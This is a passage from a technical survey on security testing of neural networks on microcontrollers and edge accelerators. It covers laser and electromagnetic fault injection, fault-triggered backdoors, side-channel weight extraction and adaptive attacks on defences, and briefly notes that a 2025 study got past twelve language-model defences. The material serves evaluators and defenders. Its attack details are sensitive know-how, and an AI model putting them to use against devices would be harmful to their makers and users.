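In simulation, the top bit of the second weight in each group was the most damaging target. The researchers then placed the laser there and fired only when the processor read one of the selected weights. Forcing five bits reduced accuracy from 92% to 39%, and forcing ten reduced it to 25%. Further faults did not reduce it any more. These figures are averages over 100 inferences, so the 95% confidence interval around 39% runs from roughly 30% to 49%.

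The laser results followed the simulation closely. The real attack did slightly more damage, perhaps because the spot also hit neighbouring cells. For evaluators this agreement matters more than the accuracy figures, because they can search for the worst bits on a PC and use the laser only to confirm the result. They still have to map the chip's memory first. The test firmware also helped to time the laser by sending a signal just before each weight was read. An attacker without that signal would have to infer the timing from the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. The same laser can help to steal a model, because if forcing a bit to 1 changes the output, the bit must have been 0.

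### From 620 weights to a product

The keyword spotter in MLPerf Tiny takes up 52.5 KB. If nearly all of that is 8-bit weights, it has about 85 times as many weights as the digit classifier. Five weights are 0.8% of the digit classifier's total but only 0.01% of the keyword spotter's, so five faults might do little harm to a larger network.

Dumont and colleagues argue that a network's size does not protect it, since simulated bit flips have broken networks with millions of weights. They consider mapping the flash memory of a more complex chip to be the real obstacle. ResNet-18's collapse after 13 simulated flips supports their argument, but that simulation allowed flips anywhere and in either direction (0 to 1 or 1 to 0). A laser test on a network of realistic size would make the argument much stronger.

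The result is also less likely to carry over to convolutional networks than to fully connected ones, such as the MLPerf Tiny autoencoder that monitors machine noise. A fully connected layer, like those in the digit classifier, reads each weight once per inference. A convolution applies the same filter at every position in the image, and the firmware may read the filter's weights from flash again each time. A laser pulse affects only one of these reads, so imitating a flip in the stored weight, which affects every position, could take up to 2,304 pulses in a layer with 48 × 48 output positions.

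### Why a fixed budget is the better measure

Rakin and colleagues counted the bit flips needed to reduce accuracy to chance level, and many later studies used the same measure. Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) show in *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* that this count is unreliable. They trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers, ResNet-20 and VGG-11, five times each from different random starting weights, then attacked every trained model five times, with a different sample of 256 images each time. The table gives the average number of flips over the five trained models, with the lowest and highest model averages in brackets.

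| Accuracy reached | ResNet-20 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.8 (1.6–3.6) | 3.4 (3.0–4.0) |
| 50% | 5.0 (2.4–6.6) | 7.6 (6.6–9.0) |
| 25% | 8.5 (3.6–12.4) | 15.4 (13.2–19.6) |
| 11% | 19.0 (7.0–27.4) | 73.0 (42.6–113.2) |

About 58 of the 73 bit flips needed to bring VGG-11 down to 11% accuracy are spent after it has fallen to 25%, when it is already useless. VGG-11 looks almost four times as robust as ResNet-20 if flips are counted until accuracy reaches chance level, but the two models differ by only a factor of 1.5 if the count stops at 50% accuracy.

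The number of bit flips needed is also least predictable over the last part of the drop in accuracy. Repeated attacks on one VGG-11 model needed an average of 19.6 flips to lower its accuracy to 25%, with a standard deviation of 3.8, and 113 flips to lower it to 11%, with a standard deviation of 52.

A fixed fault budget avoids both problems. The evaluator decides how many faults the attacker could realistically cause and reports the accuracy that remains after that many. Real attacks can usually cause only a few faults, because each one is difficult to place and the device may detect them. Dumont and colleagues set their limit of 20 for these reasons. If the right budget is uncertain, the evaluator can report accuracy after 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 faults.

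### Differences between training runs and architectures

Trained models still differ in robustness under a fixed budget. One ResNet-20 fell to chance level after an average of 7.0 bit flips, while another, trained in the same way, took 27.4. Comparing an unprotected copy of the weaker model with a defended copy of the stronger one could therefore show a roughly fourfold improvement even if the defence had no effect.

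Hector and colleagues also investigated conflicting results in earlier work, where the same VGG-11 model needed an average of 56.6 bit flips in one experiment and 16.4 in another. Their own runs with the original code needed close to 56. The model published for checking the result needed only 10, but its weights are very unusual. In each layer, all are near zero except for one of about 3. That one weight sets the layer's scale at about 3/127, so flipping the top bit of any other weight changes it by about 3, which is far more than its original value.

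Architecture affects where the damage occurs. In VGG-11, 22% of the bit flips were in the first convolutional layer, and they caused 51% of the loss in accuracy, because an early error grows as it passes through later layers. In a fully connected digit classifier, the location of the flips depended on the learning rate (the step size in training). With a rate of 0.01, every flip was in the last layer. With a rate of 0.1, 56% were in the second layer and none in the first. The number of flips needed to reduce accuracy to chance level differed by about 45 between the two versions. The same change in learning rate made no difference to ResNet-20.

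An evaluator who searches only the early layers could therefore miss the weak point of a fully connected network. The standard attack can miss it too. Hector and colleagues report that a very simple variation did much better on some of these networks, so the standard version had overstated their robustness. Dumont and colleagues used the standard gradient ranking on a fully connected network, so a better search might push its accuracy below 39% with five forced bits.

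### Skipped instructions

A fault can also disrupt a running program. In *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) used a laser and, in separate tests, electromagnetic pulses to make a Cortex-M4 microcontroller skip a single instruction during an inference. The network has 70,914 parameters and sorts small pictures of clothing into ten classes. On the device, it classified 77 of 100 test images correctly. Accuracy reached 88% on other sets of 100, but the researchers kept the set with the lowest score.

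The first target was the loop that calculates the 32 filters of the first convolutional layer. Skipping one jump instruction ends the loop early and leaves the remaining filters uncalculated. Stopping after about half of the filters had little effect, but stopping at the first reduced accuracy to 10%. In that case, the device repeated its prediction for the previous image because the old results were still in RAM.

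On a smart lock, this could let a stranger in right after the owner. An accuracy of 10% looks like random failure and doesn't reveal that risk, so a fault test on a lock should also measure how often the attacker gets the answer they want. Clearing the RAM between inferences would prevent this particular attack.

The other two targets were in the first fully connected layer. One fault corrupted a neuron's bias, the constant it adds to its weighted sum. The other skipped the instruction that sets negative activations to zero.

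| Fault | Accuracy in simulation | With a laser | With electromagnetic pulses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Bias of neuron 0 | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Bias of neuron 1 | 26% | 26% | 37% |
| Bias of neuron 2 | 40% | 41% | 56% |
| Bias of neuron 3 | 28% | 28% | 35% |
| Negative activations kept | About 74% | 74% | 61% |

With a corrupted bias on neuron 0, the network classified about half of the images as "T-shirt". A single well-placed fault can do as much damage as several forced weight bits, although the networks in the two studies differ too much for a direct comparison.

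The laser results matched the simulation to within one percentage point. The electromagnetic pulses were less repeatable. Some had no effect, some crashed the board, and some caused a different error from the one intended. These unintended errors explain the 61% in the bottom row, where pulses sometimes set positive activations to zero. A simulation of skipped instructions would not have shown this effect.

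The results also depend on the software library, which is another reason to test the firmware that ships. Gaine and colleagues simulated the same kind of fault with CMSIS-NN, ARM's optimized library for neural networks, which arranges the convolution differently. With one instruction skipped, the model classified 98 of 100 images as "T-shirt".

Corrupted code can also be a problem on larger devices. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that bit flips also threaten networks compiled into executable programs. Earlier defences had concentrated on the weights.

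### Backdoors triggered by a fault

All the faults described so far damage a normal network. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) instead prepared the network in advance with a backdoor, so that one small fault makes it give the answer the attacker chose. The trigger never appears in the camera image.

One attack starts with finding a fault that changes one byte in a predictable way, for example by setting one value in a layer's output to 127. The attacker then builds a network that responds to that value with a fixed answer. One method inserts the value into 10% of the examples during training and gives those examples the attacker's label. The other edits the weights of the finished 8-bit model and needs no training data. Without the fault, digit classifiers trained with the first method scored 99.3% to 99.4%,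 and the edited one scored 97.4%.

The attacker therefore needs access to the model before the maker installs it and to the device later. They also need an identical chip to practise on.

Hommes and colleagues tested electromagnetic pulses and brief drops in the supply voltage on Cortex-M4 chips. They report two success rates. The fault success rate is the share of all attempts, including crashes and attempts that had no effect, that produce the intended change. The backdoor success rate is the share of those successful faults that lead to the attacker's chosen answer. In the device tests the backdoor success rate was always 100%, so the fault success rate alone determined how often the attack worked.

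| Task and place of the fault | Fault success, electromagnetic | Fault success, voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, copying the input image | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| Digits, first convolutional layer | 20.2% | 99.9% |
| Digits, second convolutional layer | 17.8% | 100.0% |
| Digits, one instruction in the second layer | 13.0% | No result |
| CIFAR-10, second convolutional layer | 5.8% | 100.0% |

The voltage tests used a different board with a slower clock, so the table doesn't prove that voltage drops are the more reliable method in general.

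A low success rate may be enough if the attacker can try again. With success rate p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 13% chance of success, an attacker has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. In the experiment, 76% of the first successes came within ten attempts. At a success rate of 5.8% per attempt, the attacker needs 51 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. A burglar alone with a lock could probably make that many attempts, but someone who has to fool a camera as a car drives past could not.

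Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal such a backdoor. The same faults did not change the accuracy of normal networks, so a fault test on a clean copy of the model would not reveal a problem. Hommes and colleagues also tried four common backdoor detectors, three of which look for a trigger in the input or observe how the network reacts to altered inputs. On the digit classifiers, all four detected a backdoor triggered by a changed pixel, but only one detected the backdoor in the second layer. On CIFAR-10, none detected the second-layer backdoor.

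### What a fault test has to report

The fault model should state what changes, in which direction and for how long, and which bits or instructions the attacker can reach during one inference. The report should also say whether the faults were simulated or physical, and whether the firmware sent a timing signal, as it did in Dumont et al., Gaine et al. and Hommes et al. The attacker's budget also includes equipment, which Gaine et al. estimate costs about €100,000 for a laser set-up and €30,000 for an electromagnetic one.

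Success rates should be calculated over all attempts. If 600 out of 1,000 attempts have no effect, 250 crash the device, 100 cause some other error and 50 do what the attacker wants, the success rate is 5%. Leaving out the crashes and the attempts without effect would raise it to 33%. Crashes should be counted separately, because a crash may be harmless in a toy but a success for someone who wants to switch off an alarm.

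When an attack needs several faults in the same inference, its chance of success falls sharply as each fault becomes less reliable. If each fault succeeds independently with probability p, all S faults succeed with probability p^S. Five faults all succeed 59% of the time at 90% each, but only 0.5% of the time at 34.3% each. An attack that needs five forced bits is therefore practical only with a very repeatable method such as the laser, while a backdoor that needs one fault also works with a much less reliable method.

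To show that an attack is repeatable, the evaluator should repeat it with the same settings on other inputs, on other days and on other chips of the same type. Hommes and colleagues took more than 800 measurements on each of 100 images and found that the success rate was stable across images. Their result doesn't show how well the same settings would work on another chip.

The number of trained models to test depends on the claim. For a product that ships with one fixed set of weights, the evaluator should attack exactly those weights, using several samples of images for the search, and repeat the test whenever the maker retrains the model. To claim that an architecture or defence resists faults, the evaluator needs to test several trained models. Hector and colleagues trained five models and attacked each one five times, which is a reasonable minimum. The report should give the result for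 the worst model as well as the average.

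## Model extraction and side-channel leakage

An attacker with physical access to a device may try to copy its model, either to avoid the cost of training one or to prepare an input attack on the copy. The attacker can train the copy on the device's outputs, record the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions while it runs the model, or cause faults and compare the outputs. In the literature, a "stolen model" can mean either a rough imitation or the exact weights.

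### Four ways to score a stolen model

| Result | Formula | Use to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Similar accuracy | (1/n) × Σᵢ 1{C(xᵢ) = yᵢ}, compared with the same figure for T | A working product without the cost of training |
| High fidelity | (1/n) × Σᵢ 1{C(xᵢ) = T(xᵢ)} | A stand-in for preparing input attacks |
| Recovered weights | (1/m) × Σⱼ 1{ŵⱼ = wⱼ} | Full-access attacks on the real model |
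| Recovered architecture | (1/k) × Σₗ 1{âₗ = aₗ} | A starting point for recovering the weights |

T is the target, C is the copy, and yᵢ is the correct answer for test input xᵢ. 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The target has m weights w and k layers. The type and size of a layer are written as a, and a hat marks the attacker's estimate.

Suppose the target and the copy each classify 85 of 100 images correctly. Fidelity is 100% if they give the same wrong answers on the same 15 images, but only 70% if they make their errors on different images. Fidelity can also exceed accuracy. Huckelberry and colleagues' surrogates agreed with the person detector more often than they classified images correctly.

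An extracted model can give the same answers as the original even when their weights don't match position by position, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves every answer unchanged. An evaluator should therefore pair up the two models' neurons before comparing weights.

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) reports further examples from simulated power analysis of image classifiers. In a CIFAR-10 network with about 550,000 weights, the attack sometimes recovered the 128 final-layer weights for one class with the wrong sign. These are only 0.02% of the total, but the copy then consistently got that class wrong. In a larger network, VGG-11, the attack got many weights in one fully connected layer wrong, but the copy still matched the original's accuracy of 92.78% because those weights multiply inputs that are always zero.

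### From the chip to a set of traces

Switching a bit inside a chip takes a little energy, so power use and electromagnetic emissions depend slightly on the data. A measurement goes through five steps:

1. Set a trigger. The oscilloscope has to start recording at the same point in every inference. Test firmware can raise an output pin just before the operation of interest. An attacker without that signal has to recognize the operation's pattern.
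2. Record the traces. A trace is the list of measurements from one run. The tester stores each trace with its input.
3. Align the traces. Interrupts and timing variations shift the operation within the recording, so the tester slides each trace until it best matches a reference. On a graphics chip that can run the same operation in a different clock cycle each time, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, also averaged over three to five cycles.
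4. Run a statistical test to see whether the traces depend on the data.
5. Try to recover the secret, and count how many traces this takes.

An attacker may be able to see a model's architecture in a side-channel trace without any statistical analysis. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes convolutions as repeating patterns in the trace and the ReLU activation function as sharp spikes. The duration of each pattern helps the attacker work out kernel sizes and the number of neurons. Counting the layers is harder on hardware that performs many operations at once.

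### The leakage test

The usual statistical test is test vector leakage assessment, or TVLA, which Goodwill, Jaffe and colleagues described in 2011. The tester records one group of traces with the same fixed input every time and another with random inputs, mixing the two in random order. For every time sample in the trace, the tester then calculates:

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

The means, variances s² and trace counts n are those of the two groups. By convention, an absolute value of t above 4.5 counts as leakage. Without leakage, a single time sample has about a seven in a million chance of crossing that threshold. A trace of 31,000 samples therefore has up to a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, so the tester should repeat the test with new traces and check that the same sample crosses the threshold again with the same sign.

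Passing the test doesn't prove that the device is secure, because the value of t depends on how many traces the tester records. Suppose the two means differ by 0.02 millivolts and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 millivolts. With 10,000 traces in each group, t is 2.8 and the device passes, but with 50,000 it fails because t rises to 6.3. The test can also miss a leak if the probe is in the wrong place or the fixed input happens to behave like an average one. Because it compares only means, it misses leaks that appear only in the variance or in a combination of several time samples.

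Failing the leakage test does not prove that an attacker can extract anything useful. When the two groups of measurements use different inputs, the test may only be detecting the difference in inputs, which the attacker already knows. Varying one weight while keeping the input fixed is a more relevant test, but even a leak from the weights may be too weak to exploit. Horvath and colleagues ran such a test on a small language model on an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, and detected leakage from individual weights with an antenna well away from the chip.

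They then tried to recover weights from a metre away, through glass. They assumed the attacker already knew seven weights and wanted the eighth, which had 5,106 possible values. After 2 million traces, the correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for a third. They conclude that the leakage is real but the attack is not yet practical.

### Recovering a weight by correlation

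Most attacks on weights use correlation power analysis. The attacker knows the input and, for each possible value of the weight, predicts how many bits of the result would be 1. The more strongly a value's predictions correlate with the measured power, the more likely that value is to be right.

For example, suppose the possible weights include 3 and 5, and the attacker feeds in 1, 3, 5 and 7. With a weight of 3, the products are 3, 9, 15 and 21, which contain 2, 2, 4 and 3 ones in binary. With a weight of 5, the counts are 2, 4, 3 and 3. If the measured power follows 2, 2, 4, 3, the weight is more likely to be 3 than 5.

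A weight of 6 gives the same counts as 3, because doubling a positive number only shifts its bits. The network adds the next product to the first, and this sum usually distinguishes 6 from 3. Horvath and colleagues therefore recommend attacking the first two weights of a filter together.

An attacker can also count the bits that change when a new sum replaces the old one in a register. This count, the Hamming distance, worked better in the simulations by Qaiss and colleagues. Their attack on the CIFAR-10 network needed 5,000 noise-free traces to produce a copy of about equal accuracy, and 20,000 when it counted the ones in each sum.

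### The trace budget

The natural budget for these attacks is the number of traces to success. If the evaluator repeats the attack many times with N traces each, then:

success rate(N) = successful attacks / all attacks

The budget is the smallest N at which this rate reaches a stated level, such as 90%. The report also has to define success, because recovering one weight is much easier than recovering a layer. If the errors are independent, an 80% chance of recovering each of ten values gives only an 11% chance of recovering all ten.

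Some attacks, such as profiled attacks, need separate measurement counts for two devices. The attacker first studies an identical device with known data, then records measurements from the victim's device, where there is usually much less time. A single total would hide the tighter limit on the victim's device.

### Reading hidden class scores

Coqueret and Sentieys (2023), in *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence*, used a profiled attack to recover the logits, the scores before softmax, from an 8-bit digit classifier with ten classes. The classifier ran on an STM32F767 board with a 216 MHz Cortex-M7 processor. The researchers held an electromagnetic probe near the chip and used a 2.5 GHz oscilloscope to record its emissions during the softmax function, which leaks each logit's value when loading it from memory.

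For profiling, they recorded 1.9 million traces of 31,000 samples each. A trained classifier gives most classes low scores, so they changed the softmax code on the profiling device to make every possible value equally common. They then tried three ways of reading the logits from new traces, repeating each attack ten times.

| Method | Traces of the same input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Template attack, which assumes normally distributed noise | 11 | 66% average success; one logit never recovered |
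| Multinomial logistic regression | 10 | About 80% average success |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 5 | All ten logits recovered |

Ten successes in ten attacks are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74% at 95% confidence. The test conditions also favored the attacker, because the firmware supplied the trigger and the compiler's optimizations were switched off. Coqueret and Sentieys argue that an attacker could easily set the trigger without the firmware's help because softmax has a recognizable pattern. A stricter test would use the shipped firmware and separate boards for profiling and attack.

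They gave the recovered logits to ZOO, an input attack that estimates a gradient from scores. They allowed at most 10,000 iterations with five traces each, or 50,000 traces per adversarial example. This assumes one input per iteration, but a two-sided gradient estimate needs at least two, which would double the maximum to 100,000 traces. At 30 inferences a second, collecting that many would take about an hour, and the profiling would take about 18 hours.

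ZOO only finishes an image once it fools the target, so the reported success rate for finished images is 100% by definition. The rate for images from a surrogate with the same architecture is 56.6%. Coqueret and Sentieys say that 10,000 iterations are sometimes too few, but don't report how often. The average L2 change of 7.54 is large enough to be clearly visible. For a 28 × 28 image with values between 0 and 1, it corresponds to a typical change of about 69 per pixel on a 0–255 scale.

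### Threat models that assume hidden scores

Despite these limits, the experiment undermines the assumption that attackers can learn nothing beyond the label from a device that outputs only labels. The attacker does not need to know the model's architecture, or to see the device's output, since the highest logit identifies the chosen class.

A side channel that leaks the logits can give the attacker better information than the device's score output, because the logits still differ when the softmax scores have saturated. An attack that fails on the scores may therefore work on the recovered logits, although their 8-bit rounding can still hide the effect of very small changes to the image.

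A threat model should therefore assume label-only access just for attackers who can't get a probe near the chip, such as a passer-by at a doorbell. If the attacker owns a unit, the evaluator should run score-based attacks with the logits and multiply the number of queries by the traces needed per query to get the total number of traces. Removing the scores from the device's output makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

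### Extraction by faults

Faults can also reveal weights. *SNIFF* (2020) describes its method as the first to extract a model through faults, and claims to recover the exact parameters. Dumont and colleagues simulated a version suited to their laser, which can only force bits to 1. If forcing a bit to 1 changes the output, the attacker learns that the bit was 0. If the output stays the same for every input, the attacker assumes the bit was already 1.

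Their simulated target was a digit classifier with layers of 128, 64 and 10 neurons and about 109,000 parameters. Using 500 random images, they recovered 91.9% of the leading bits. They read a bit as 1 if a fault in it had no effect on any of the images, so every error is a 0 mistaken for a 1. If half the bits were 0, the method would have misread about 16% of the 0s.

A leading bit gives only the sign of a weight. An attacker who recovers 91.9% of the leading bits knows about 11.5% of all weight bits and may not know a single weight exactly. Dumont and colleagues expect this to be enough to train a good copy, but they didn't train one, so they report no fidelity. They base this expectation on a 2022 attack in which Rakin and colleagues used RowHammer to extract bits from a PC's memory. The attacker used those bits to limit the range of each weight during training and needed less than 10%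 of the original training data to make a high-fidelity copy.

The simulation also leaves out the time needed to inject the faults. An attacker can identify a 0 from the first image, but needs all 500 to identify a 1. If half of the 109,000 bits are 1, those bits alone take about 27 million faulty inferences, or about ten days at 30 a second. The simulation also compares complete outputs, and many of the changes would not be visible on a device that shows only a label. An attacker could still detect them by recovering the scores from electromagnetic emissions.

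In cryptography, a safe-error attack extracts information from a fault that has no visible effect. The same group later developed this approach for networks on microcontrollers, using inputs crafted to reveal more of the 0 bits.

### Results on commercial edge accelerators

The strongest recent results come from Nvidia's Jetson boards, which are much more powerful than microcontrollers and are common in robots and smart cameras. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from the running sums in convolutions. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* reports that the attack took about 15 million traces, collected over ten days.

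*Kraken* greatly reduced the number of traces needed. Horvath and colleagues attacked a Jetson Orin Nano running an 8-bit network with two convolutional layers, and recovered all 288 weights of the first. Their equipment was a small magnetic-field probe, an amplifier and an oscilloscope taking 20 billion samples a second. The chip's silicon is exposed, so they didn't have to open a package. They used infrared images to find the processing blocks and the leakage test to decide where to place the probe.

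The improvement comes from using more of each trace. The graphics chip multiplies the same weight by 16 inputs at once, so the attack predicts the combined power of all 16 results. The paper gives the average number of traces as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. In one example, combining three moments when the chip used the same weight reduced the number to about 10,000. The paper gives no recording time, but 100,000 to 300,000 traces would take 1.6 to 4.8 hours at the speed of the earlier attack.

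The attack required control over the input. Each result depended on four weights, so Horvath and colleagues set three of the four inputs to zero and recovered one weight at a time. An attacker who can replace the camera signal can do this for the first layer. The inputs to deeper layers are the outputs of earlier layers, which the attacker can't set directly.

Quantization makes the search for weight values easier. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, and the scale usually depends on the largest weight in a layer or block. Horvath and colleagues point out that the attacker therefore knows, before taking any measurements, that at least one weight lies at the end of the integer range.

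Results on other accelerators are narrower. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes an attack on a highly parallel design. The attack recovered filter weights from two layers, but only for filters with one input and one output channel. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes protection for small tensor processors. It cites TPUXtract, a 2025 framework for extracting hyperparameters, the settings that define a network's architecture.

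### From one layer to a complete model

Recovering a whole model is much harder than recovering its first layer, because the attacker needs the earlier weights to calculate the inputs to each later layer. Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker who had the architecture and noise-free traces, and measured how the difficulty grows with depth.

| Network | Layers to extract | Weights | Traces for a copy of equal accuracy |
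|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-10 network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11, so the number of layers seems to matter much more than the number of weights. Attacking ResNet-18 with 200,000 traces already cost more than $5,000 in computing time. Exact recovery is even harder. For the small network, 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight, although fewer than ten noise-free traces are enough to recover a complete key of AES, a standard cipher.

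Part of the difficulty comes from the 16-bit floating-point numbers in these networks. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring numbers are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.003 to 8 still gives 8. Two slightly different weights can therefore produce the same sum and the same power use. An 8-bit integer model adds its products exactly, so it should avoid this problem. Qaiss and colleagues think integer models may be easier to attack but did not test any. Deep layers also produce less varied values, often zeros, which would remain a problem in integer models.

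Noise strongly affects how many weights an attack can recover. Qaiss and colleagues estimated a realistic noise level by matching their simulation to the published *BarraCUDA* results. With 12.24 million traces at that level, they recovered 33.9% of the first-layer weights of a trained image classifier and 1.74% of the second-layer weights. With random weights, random inputs and all the preceding weights supplied by the simulation, they recovered 85.76% and 76.39%. An evaluator should therefore attack trained weights with natural inputs and let errors in one layer affect the next. The noise estimate is indirect, and the newer *Kraken* method gets more information from each trace, so these percentages don't set a limit for every attack.

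An attacker who recovers only a few of a model's layers can still benefit from them. Qaiss and colleagues built a copy of the target model by keeping the layers they had recovered and training the rest. The more layers they kept, the less training data they needed to come close to the target's accuracy, and the more often adversarial examples from the copy also fooled the target.

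## Testing defences within the device's memory, time and energy

A maker whose product fails these tests can retrain the model, filter its inputs, add a detector or protect the stored weights. Any defence must hold up against an attacker who knows how it works and must fit on the device along with everything else. Many papers test only one of these requirements.

### Building an adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. The tester first decides what counts as success. If the device rejects suspicious inputs, an attempt succeeds only if it produces a wrong answer without being rejected. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

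The tester then finds the part of the defence that stops ordinary attacks. If that part rounds the colours, the straight-through estimator can supply a gradient. If it adds random noise, the attack can average its gradient over many runs. A detector goes into the attack's objective:

minimize over x′: distance(x, x′) + c₁ × L(x′) + c₂ × max(D(x′) − τ, 0)

L is small when the model gives the wrong answer, D is the detector's score, and τ is the score above which the detector raises an alarm. The constants c₁ and c₂ balance the three goals. Without the last term, the attack may return an image that the detector spots, even though a slightly different image would fool both the model and the detector. Finally, the tester runs the resulting images on the defended device, because the attack may have used a simplified copy of the defence.

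In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all thirteen defences they examined from leading machine-learning conferences, although the defences' developers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. One defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its output jumps as the input changes, much as a quantized model's does, so ordinary gradient attacks fail. The team instead estimated a direction for the attack from many random points around each image, and accuracy collapsed. No single method would have worked on all thirteen defences, so running a standard attack package isn't enough.

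Later studies found much the same. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined defences that do extra computation on each input. None improved significantly on an ordinary robust model, and some weakened the model while slowing it down. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) got past twelve defences for language models, most with attack success rates above 90%, although most of the papers that introduced those defences had reported rates near zero.

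### What to measure on the board

The tester should measure the cost on the product's own board, using the same firmware with the defence switched on and off.

| Quantity | How to measure it | What testers easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flash | Difference in firmware size | Code, templates and lookup tables as well as weights |
| RAM | Peak use during one inference | Buffers that can't share the network's arena because both are in use at once |
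| Mean latency | Time from camera frame to released decision | Preprocessing and any second run of the network |
| Worst-case latency | Longest time over many inputs, with interrupts on | Inputs chosen to be slow |
| Energy per inference | Voltage × current, added up over the whole cycle | Time spent awake after the network has finished |
| Clean accuracy lost | Deployed model with and without the defence, on the same images | Ordinary inputs that a detector rejects |

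Pixel Defend, one of the defences in Costa and Pinto's study, is too large for the board they used. It uses a generative network trained on normal images to rebuild each input image without the attacker's changes. The network has more than 2 million parameters, which take up more than 2 MB at one byte each. The board, a NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q, has 512 KB of flash, and the reduced ResNet for CIFAR-10 takes about 96 KB. The generative network is about 20 times as large as the model it protects and four times as large as the flash memory. Even with 4-bit weights, it would need about 1 MB, twice the board's flash.

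Pixel Defend would also be far too slow. It rebuilds the image one colour value at a time, and each value depends on the earlier ones, so a simple implementation runs the generator 3,072 times for a CIFAR-10 image. Huckelberry and colleagues measured 0.033 seconds per run for a much smaller classifier on their fastest board. Even at that speed, cleaning one image would take 101 seconds.

### Six defences before and after quantization

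Costa and Pinto tested four defences that change the training and two that filter the input:

- Defensive distillation trains the model on another model's smoothed probabilities.
- PGD adversarial training adds images attacked with PGD to the training data.
- Ensemble adversarial training adds images made by attacking other networks.
- Sinkhorn adversarial training also uses PGD images, but with a loss that pulls the network's representations of the original and attacked images together.
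- Feature Squeezing reduces the number of colour levels and smooths the image.
- Pixel Defend rebuilds the image as described above.

The table shows the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under two attacks prepared on the float model. AutoAttack could change each colour value by up to about 1/255. C&W-L∞ had no fixed limit, so the table also gives the typical (root-mean-square) change per value, calculated from the published L2 distances.

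| Defence | Clean accuracy | After AutoAttack | After C&W-L∞ | Typical C&W change in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 9.8% | 5.6% | 1.2 |
| Defensive distillation | 82.6% | 65.7% | 5.0% | 1.2 |
| PGD adversarial training | 81.8% | 73.2% | 18.0% | 3.0 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 85.6% | 8.2% | 4.0% | 1.2 |
| Sinkhorn adversarial training | 81.3% | 72.3% | 19.0% | 3.0 |
| Feature Squeezing | 83.0% | 70.6% | 71.4% | 1.2 |
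| Pixel Defend | 84.9% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 1.2 |

The comparison that ranks Feature Squeezing best is unfair. Costa and Pinto generated new attacks against each model retrained with one of the four training methods, but tested the two filters on images made for the undefended model, so the filters never faced an adaptive attack. They explain that filters are known to cause gradient masking, but that is a reason to build an adaptive attack. He, Wei and colleagues had already shown in *Adversarial Example Defense* (2017) that an attacker who takes Feature Squeezing into account can get past it.

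PGD and Sinkhorn training improved robustness. C&W had to change each value by about three steps instead of 1.2, and it still did less damage. The gain is small, however, because three steps is well within the common limit of 8/255. As on the float model, distillation protected against AutoAttack but not against C&W, whose changes were no larger than on the undefended model. Ensemble training had almost no effect.

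Costa and Pinto call a defence successful if accuracy under attack stays within 20 percentage points of the undefended model's clean accuracy. They found that any defence that met this standard on a float model also met it on the integer versions, but a defence could meet it on an integer version and fail on the float model. With distillation, for example, accuracy under the L2 version of the Square Attack was 50% for the float CIFAR-10 model and 80% for the 8-bit one. The gap is probably due more to rounded scores hiding the gradient than to the defence, because even the undefended 8-bit model kept 67.8% accuracy.

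As on the undefended model, the Boundary Attack missed much smaller changes that fool the model. With PGD training, the 8-bit model kept 79.5% accuracy under this attack, whose changes had an average L2 distance of 3.42. Its accuracy was only 43.4% on DeepFool images generated from the float version, with changes of 0.42.

#### When filtering fails

Feature Squeezing met the 20-point standard against every attack on CIFAR-10 and the person detector, but it failed on the coffee images, where the 8-bit model's accuracy was 15.2% against C&W-L∞ and 14.4% against AutoAttack. These two attacks typically changed the coffee images by 1.6 and 1.9 steps, respectively, compared with 1.2 steps or less for the full-access attacks on the other two tasks.

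These figures don't set a clear threshold. On the coffee task, DeepFool's changes of about half a step reduced accuracy to 63.5%, while the Boundary Attack's changes of about 17 steps left it at 75.5%. Boundary Attack images usually lie just past the decision boundary, so almost any smoothing may push them back across it. Costa and Pinto suggest the filter works less well when an attack changes too many pixels, because a changed pixel then has no clean neighbours. But C&W-L∞ also changed every colour value in the CIFAR-10 images, and the filter still worked.

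#### Cost in accuracy and computation

The training methods add no work at inference, so they all fit on a microcontroller, but they reduce accuracy. The 8-bit person detector's clean accuracy fell from 91.0% to 78.5% with PGD training, 74.8% with ensemble training and 77.9% with Sinkhorn training, all below MLPerf Tiny's minimum of 80%. On CIFAR-10, only ensemble training kept accuracy above the 85% minimum.

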